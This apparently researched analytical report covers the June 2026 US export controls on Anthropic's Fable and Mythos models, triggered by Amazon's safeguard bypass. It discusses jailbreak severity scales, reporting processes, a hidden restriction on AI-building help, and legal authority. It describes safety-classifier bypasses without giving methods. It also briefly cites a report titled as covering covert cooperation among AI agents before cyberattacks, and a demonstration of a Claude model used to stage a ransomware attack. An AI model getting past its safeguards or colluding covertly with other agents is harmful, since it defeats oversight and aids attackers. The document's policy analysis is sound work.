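Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable was released.

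On Friday, June 12, senior officials met to discuss Amazon's findings. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at the findings and that officials felt they had "proof". The officials then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that a specific bypass is less dangerous than a jailbreak that removes all the safeguards. He asked for more time and information but didn't agree to withdraw the models, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

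IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's side recalls a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. *The Once and Future Fable 2* suggests both accounts could be true if officials saw the earlier conversations as begging and set the deadline to force a decision.

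The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone, including the approved defenders who used Mythos 5.

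Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, that he thought the administration had used export controls but wanted to block Americans too. Officials had first asked Anthropic, in calls earlier that day, to withdraw the models altogether, which supports his view.

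### Judging the answer or the model behind it

Anthropic judged how serious the bypass was by what the bypass had produced. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic later tested this more fully and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. All eight models tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

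Anthropic ran these tests itself, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response did not seem to match the findings. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete, autonomous attacks.

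Officials paid more attention to the model behind the filter. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the level that Mythos had set. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. That was a much broader failure than Amazon's, but the official's reasoning explains why the US government didn't respond with export controls, which it first used to restrict an AI model in June.

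A narrow bypass of a very capable model could still justify a suspension if it might lead to a broader one:

suspend if p × H > C

Here p is the chance that the bypass can reach the dangerous capabilities, H is the harm that would follow before anyone closed it, and C is the cost of taking the model offline. With invented values of 1,000 for H and 50 for C, officials should suspend the model when p is above 5%. The officials had known about the bypass for a day, while Anthropic could cite thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak as evidence that p was low.

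Amazon's test couldn't establish p, because it used flaws that weaker models can also find. A more informative test would have applied the same method, with the filters on, to flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the method exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe such a test.

Some officials blamed Anthropic's reaction more than the bypass. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official complaining of the company's "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), another said that, without a model nobody could jailbreak, the solution might simply be for the company to change its attitude. A source close to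 Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

A provider's attitude is relevant because a provider that takes every report seriously is safer than one that dismisses them. But attitude is a poor basis for a rule, because the next company can't know how much concern it has to show. The administration had also fought Anthropic over military uses of its models and labelled it a supply chain risk, which makes it harder to tell how much of the decision was technical.

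### The experts' letter

Security professionals began to object that weekend. *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* had more than 40 signatures by Sunday evening, and AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reported more than 100 by Tuesday. The signatories included executives from the security companies Sophos and Veracode.

The letter argues that a model must be able to recognize insecure code in order to write secure code, so this ability should not count as offensive. It also says that GPT-5.5, several Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could reproduce the results. The signatories present this as their "understanding" of the research, so many of them had probably not read Amazon's report. Their knowledge of what the other models can do is better evidence, because many use such models for security work every day.

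Not all of them wanted AI regulation, but if there was to be any, they asked for scientific evaluations with input from industry and academia, a democratic process for making the rules, transparent enforcement with time to fix problems, and no more restriction than public safety requires. A 90-minute deadline with no written account of the problem did not meet most of these conditions, even if the officials were right about the danger.

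Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to attack a machine with ransomware during a demonstration that week. He took this as a reason to strengthen networks rather than police models. The demonstration also suggests that the weaker models' safeguards needed attention while the government was concentrating on Fable.

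### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, where they met officials and researchers from CAISI. The talks ended early the next week with the controls still in place, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

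By then Anthropic had retrained the classifier to block Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, though this also produced more false positives. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration, so the retrained classifier may have prevented very little for the tasks in Amazon's report. It would matter more if the method could have led Fable to flaws that Opus can't find.

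Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is true, the government acted against a filter that its own testers rated highly. But only Anthropic, the company CAISI was testing, has made that assessment public. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), a US senator asked the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on leading models.

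Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for testing. Earlier access will let officials look for a bypass before a launch, which is much easier for everyone than a recall.

### The proposed severity scale

The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious the disputed bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

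An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- Capability gain (G): how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- Breadth (B): for how many different targets or offensive tasks does it work?
- Ease of weaponisation (W): how little effort and skill does someone who knows the method need to turn it into an attack?
- Discoverability (D): how easily can an attacker get hold of the method?

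The scores then combine as follows:

level = 0 if G = 0; otherwise, the level that matches G + B + W + D

The first part of the rule means that a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores zero, however easy it is to use. Assessors can raise the score the rule produces, for instance if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in very common software, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many offensive tasks scores CJS-4, while help with a basic database attack that common tutorials explain scores CJS-0.

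CNAS proposed a similar set of criteria before Anthropic published its full draft. The table applies both to the Amazon case:

| Question | Anthropic | CNAS | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the new help? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Nothing new, by Anthropic's tests; officials disagreed |
| How many tasks does it cover? | Breadth | Universality | Several flaws, but one kind of task |
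| How easy is it to use in an attack? | Ease of weaponisation | – | Little skill needed, but the result was not a complete attack |
| Who can get the method? | Discoverability | Diffusion | Few people at first; news reports described it within days |
| Does it work in long, autonomous tasks? | – | Depth | No public evidence |

On Anthropic's scale, a bypass's rating depends mostly on the first row, G. If weaker models can do the same work, G is 0 and the bypass scores CJS-0. If officials decided that the method gave access to slightly more capability than other tools and scored G as 1, the other three scores would count too. Two of them might be high, because the method was simple and soon became public, so the same bypass could rise by more than one level.

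The scale therefore narrows the dispute to something people can test, but doesn't settle it. Each side would have to show what the method gets from Fable and what other models provide without the method. CNAS's question about depth would be a useful addition, since a bypass that works for one question may fail when the model has to carry out an intrusion over many steps.

If capability gain is measured against other tools, a jailbreak of Fable is rated less serious once a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker filters, although the help the jailbreak gives is just as dangerous. This makes sense for deciding which bypass to fix first, because attackers would use the rival's model instead. But if every provider judges its own failures this way, each can cite the others' models to justify a low rating, and no bypass will look serious.

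The scale is no longer limited to Anthropic's group of partners. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own version (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It resembles CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws, and covers capability gain, scope and ease of use. A shared scale makes it harder for one company to set lenient rules for itself, though the Forum's members are all developers who benefit from low scores.

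CNAS would have two government bodies, CAISI and the NSA, take in reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each one, try it on other companies' models and rate its severity. A provider might only have to repair the filter after a bypass rated minor, but a severe rating could lead to identity checks or a shutdown. If this process had existed in June, officials could have learned within days whether weaker models found the same flaws.

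It would also help people who have no direct access to senior government officials. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who work at the AI safety organisations MATS and FAR.AI, argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks, even though companies can usually fix the ones they know about. Anthropic's new reporting programme covers cyber jailbreaks of its own model, so a researcher whose method works on several companies' models still has to contact each company.

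### Restrictions users could not see

The Amazon dispute concerned a filter that Anthropic had described publicly. Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on building advanced AI, and users could not see the restriction's effects. The restriction covered work such as designing the first stage of a model's training, the computer systems that train it, or specialised chips.

For these requests, Fable didn't switch to Opus or display a notice. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the launch system card's list of ways Anthropic could make the answers worse: rewriting the user's prompt, adding "steering vectors" (numbers that push the model's activations in a chosen direction), or adjusting the model slightly through extra training. The card disclosed the restriction, but a user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether Anthropic had weakened it.

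Anthropic had hidden the safeguard because a visible one takes longer to build, since attackers can probe it. But a notice would also help honest researchers. Without one, a researcher who gets bad advice about a training method may abandon a good idea or publish a comparison that makes Fable look weaker than it is. False positives are also harder to correct, because people can't complain about a block they don't know about.

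The policy analyst Dean Ball called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade research help without telling the user. The article in *Behold Mythos!* objects on competition grounds, because Anthropic sells AI models and the restriction made Fable less useful to people building rival ones. It compares this to Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing programs on Windows.

Within days Anthropic replaced the hidden restriction with a visible one. Fable now refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and users see a notice when this happens. The change answers Ball's objection but not the objection about competition, since Anthropic alone still decides how much help its customers get with building a rival. The notice at least lets customers measure the restriction and choose another supplier.

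### What public authorities can require

The June controls showed that the US government can stop a hosted model within hours, but the legal basis is uncertain. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Users of a hosted model never get the weights, so it's unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Bullock also thought the order might conflict with constitutional free speech protections, because courts have treated published computer code as speech. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, leaving these questions unresolved.

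Swire compares the case to the early 1990s, when US rules treated encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Companies could sell different products at home and abroad, until the Clinton administration relaxed many of the rules. A provider of a hosted model could do something similar if it knew where its users came from. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, tells developers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such checks would have kept Fable available to Americans but made it easier for the government to cut off defenders in allied countries.

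On June 2, ten days before the export controls, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the order explicitly barred mandatory government licensing. Trump had delayed an earlier version, which would have set up a voluntary system for reporting advanced releases, because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. After the export controls, officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June 2 order.

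Formally, then, a company needs no licence to release a model, but an official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first. Another person called this "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now defy the White House. Under a formal licensing law, companies would at least know what they have to prove and be able to appeal.

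The government has since written down some of its criteria but kept them private. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of leading models but decided not to publish it. The following month, groups as different as the consumer organisation Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could learn from detailed tests which capabilities to look for. But users can't judge whether a restriction is justified without knowing what level of danger triggers it.

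On September 29, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed voluntary commitments with Trump. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor could check whether a filter works as its provider describes, which outsiders could not do in June. But because the commitments are voluntary, they give the government no new power to order companies to tighten or loosen their filters.

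*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would have government agencies define levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires, much as they do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check compliance. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

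The European Union already has such a law, the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, The Next Web reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to any provider that offers a model in the EU, even if it keeps its servers and weights in the United States.
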